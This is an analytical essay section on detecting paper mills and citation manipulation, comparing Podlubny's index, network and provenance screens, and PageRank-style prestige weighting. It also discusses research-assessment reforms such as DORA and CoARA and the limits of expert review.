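A researcher's score is their h-index divided by their number of papers, so a researcher with an h-index of 32 scores 0.5 with 64 papers and 0.1 with 320. Podlubny treats a low score as a sign of possible paper-mill activity, particularly if the researcher's yearly papers and citations also rise together. Of 82 people from the 2019 mathematics list, 68% had a score below 0.3 and a correlation above 0.5 between papers and citations.

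This does not show that 68% of them did anything wrong. A productive scientist with a growing laboratory would also publish more papers and get more citations each year. Someone who publishes negative results or short technical notes, which few people cite, would have a lower index even though the work is useful.

The index also wrongly gives high scores to the clearest known fakes. Larry the cat had 12 papers and an h-index of 11, for a score of 0.92. The invented author in Abu Dhabi had 20 papers and an h-index of 19, for a score of 0.95. Podlubny's example of a conscientious mathematician scores only 0.44. The index penalises people who publish many papers that nobody cites, but a citation mill makes sure its clients' papers are cited.

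### Screening by network structure and provenance

Structural screening looks for unusual patterns in who cites or publishes with whom. Šamárek and Martinek tried three such screens on OpenAlex data about research at a Czech technical university. One looked for narrowly focused journals that cite themselves more than most. Its top ten included *Powder Technology* and the *European Journal of Operational Research*, both respected specialist journals. The researchers stress that the ranking is a guide to where to look first, not a list of bad journals.

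They then tested which features distinguish bad journals from good ones, using 167 journals that Scopus or DOAJ had dropped. They measured each feature by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dropped journal scores higher on it than a randomly chosen comparison journal, which is 0.5 for a useless feature.

Citation counts and similar features distinguished the dropped journals from randomly chosen ones with AUCs of about 0.77 to 0.86. These scores mostly reflected prominence, because the random group included many obscure journals, while the dropped journals had once been prominent enough for a major index. When the comparison group consisted of indexed journals of similar size, the AUCs for these features fell to between 0.45 and 0.48.

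The range of subjects a journal covered was the only feature that worked well for the whole group, with dropped journals publishing on a wider range (AUC 0.70). The researchers had expected self-citation to be the main sign, but dropped journals tended to cite themselves less than the others did (AUC 0.38). Among the 40 journals that DOAJ had dropped for bad practice, high citation counts were also a warning sign (AUC 0.69), so a filter that favoured well-cited journals would have favoured some of the worst ones.

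An AUC of 0.70 is too low for automatic decisions, since the screen would rank a legitimate journal as more suspect than a bad one in about three of every ten such pairs. The researchers matched journals by size and indexing but not by field or age. The test also can't show how well structural features detect bad journals that no index has flagged. The evidence for the concentration index that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed has a similar gap, since nobody has investigated most of the high scorers.

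Provenance screening checks where a paper's authors work, who funds them, and whether they have a plausible history together. Leslie McIntosh of Digital Science, whose approach Dominy describes, compares a paper to a painting, which is easier to forge than the record of its past owners. An astronomy paper by an oncologist and an oceanographer would look odd, and a private address or a hotel listed as an institution is another warning sign. McIntosh's team used such evidence to expose a network that had placed 120 fake papers in 56 journals over ten years.

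That case shows that the method can uncover a large operation, but Dominy gives no error rates for the checks. Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many wrong flags, as with the text screen for cancer papers. McIntosh cites an estimate that 2% of journal submissions come from paper mills. If a screen caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The people wrongly flagged would probably include newcomers, refugees without a university post, and researchers who had just started working across disciplines.

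Dominy also describes projects to verify authors' identities. These would stop invented authors such as Larry and help publishers recognise people whom other publishers had caught. A real professor could still buy a place on a paper under their own name, which is what mills mainly sell.

### Weighting citations by prestige

Another repair gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited. The best-known method is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Every paper starts with a small base score. It then passes on 85% of its total score, divided equally among the works in its reference list. (The figure of 85% is the usual setting, called the damping factor.)

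Suppose k uncited papers all cite one target, and each has m references. An uncited paper has only its base score b, so it passes 0.85b ÷ m to the target. If nothing else cites the target, and we ignore the score that PageRank redistributes from papers without references, then:

target's score = b × (1 + 0.85k ÷ m)

Fifty fake papers that cite only the target multiply its score by 1 + 0.85 × 50, or 43.5. If each fake paper has 30 references, the factor is only 2.4. Prestige weighting makes each fake citation count for far less than a citation from an influential paper. A single genuine paper with a score of 100b and 30 references would add about 2.8b to the target, as much as 100 fake papers with 30 references each.

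However, the gain still grows in proportion to the number of fake papers, which cost almost nothing. With 500 fake papers of 30 references each, the factor is 15.2. A mill with enough clients also loses none of the score by using longer reference lists. Fifty fake papers pass on 42.5b in total, whether one client receives it all or 30 share it.

Fake papers can raise the target's score further if the target cites them in return. If the target cites only the 50 fakes, and the fakes cite only the target, the same score circulates between them and the factor rises from 43.5 to about 157. Papers seldom cite each other, because one usually appears first, but journals often do.

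Šamárek and Martinek tested prestige weighting on a network of journals. They added 1,250 fake citations to a journal of middling prestige, which multiplied its citation-based score by 84 but its PageRank by only 8.5. When they invented many fictitious journals to cite it, however, it rose from 172nd to 12th, so someone who can create enough sources can still get close to the top. Prestige weighting would therefore work better with a selective index, which would keep out the fictitious journals.

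The weighting also disadvantages honest researchers. A citation from a little-known regional journal counts for less even if it comes from a careful reader. The Brazilian scientist, who would score zero in a strict index, would score above zero with weighting but still rank below someone with the same number of citations from famous journals.

### Giving up counts for individuals

All these repairs leave the rewards for high scores in place, whereas reformers want to remove them. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or people by the impact factor or other journal-based measures. Signatories of the 2022 agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) go further, promising to rely mainly on expert judgement and to abandon inappropriate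 uses of the h-index as well as the impact factor. Neither document forbids all use of metrics.

Orduña-Malea argues that fake journals will last as long as authors feel compelled to publish, because the business depends on that pressure for its income. Richardson makes a similar argument to Dominy, calling the race between AI writing and AI detection "an unwinnable game altogether". If hiring committees stopped looking at citation counts, researchers would have much less reason to buy citations. But a single university can't remove that incentive alone, because its staff may later apply for jobs or grants elsewhere.

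The usual reply is that expert judgement has serious faults too. Florath cites an analysis that found an average agreement of κ = 0.17 between reviewers of the same manuscript, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each approve half of the manuscripts, a κ of 0.17 means they agree about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is for journal manuscripts, and a committee that discusses a whole career may do better. Experts can also favour friends and famous names, and in the PLOS ONE case reviewers used their position to ask for citations.

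The mathematics prizes offer some support for expert judgement. The winners chosen by committees worked in about 61% of the field's subjects, while the highly cited researchers worked in about 26%. But prize committees choose a few people from a whole discipline and can take their time, whereas a department may have to fill a post within months.

Reading every applicant's work takes a lot of time. If 200 people apply for a post, and two committee members spend an hour each on five papers per applicant, the job takes 2,000 hours. Using citation counts to pick ten finalists cuts the reading to 100 hours but restores the reward for cheating, because an applicant with bought citations can displace an honest one whose papers nobody then reads. The committee could instead pick the finalists by having one member read one paper by each applicant, which would bring the total to 300 hours. But if readers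 agree as little as journal reviewers do, the choice of finalists would depend heavily on who read which paper.
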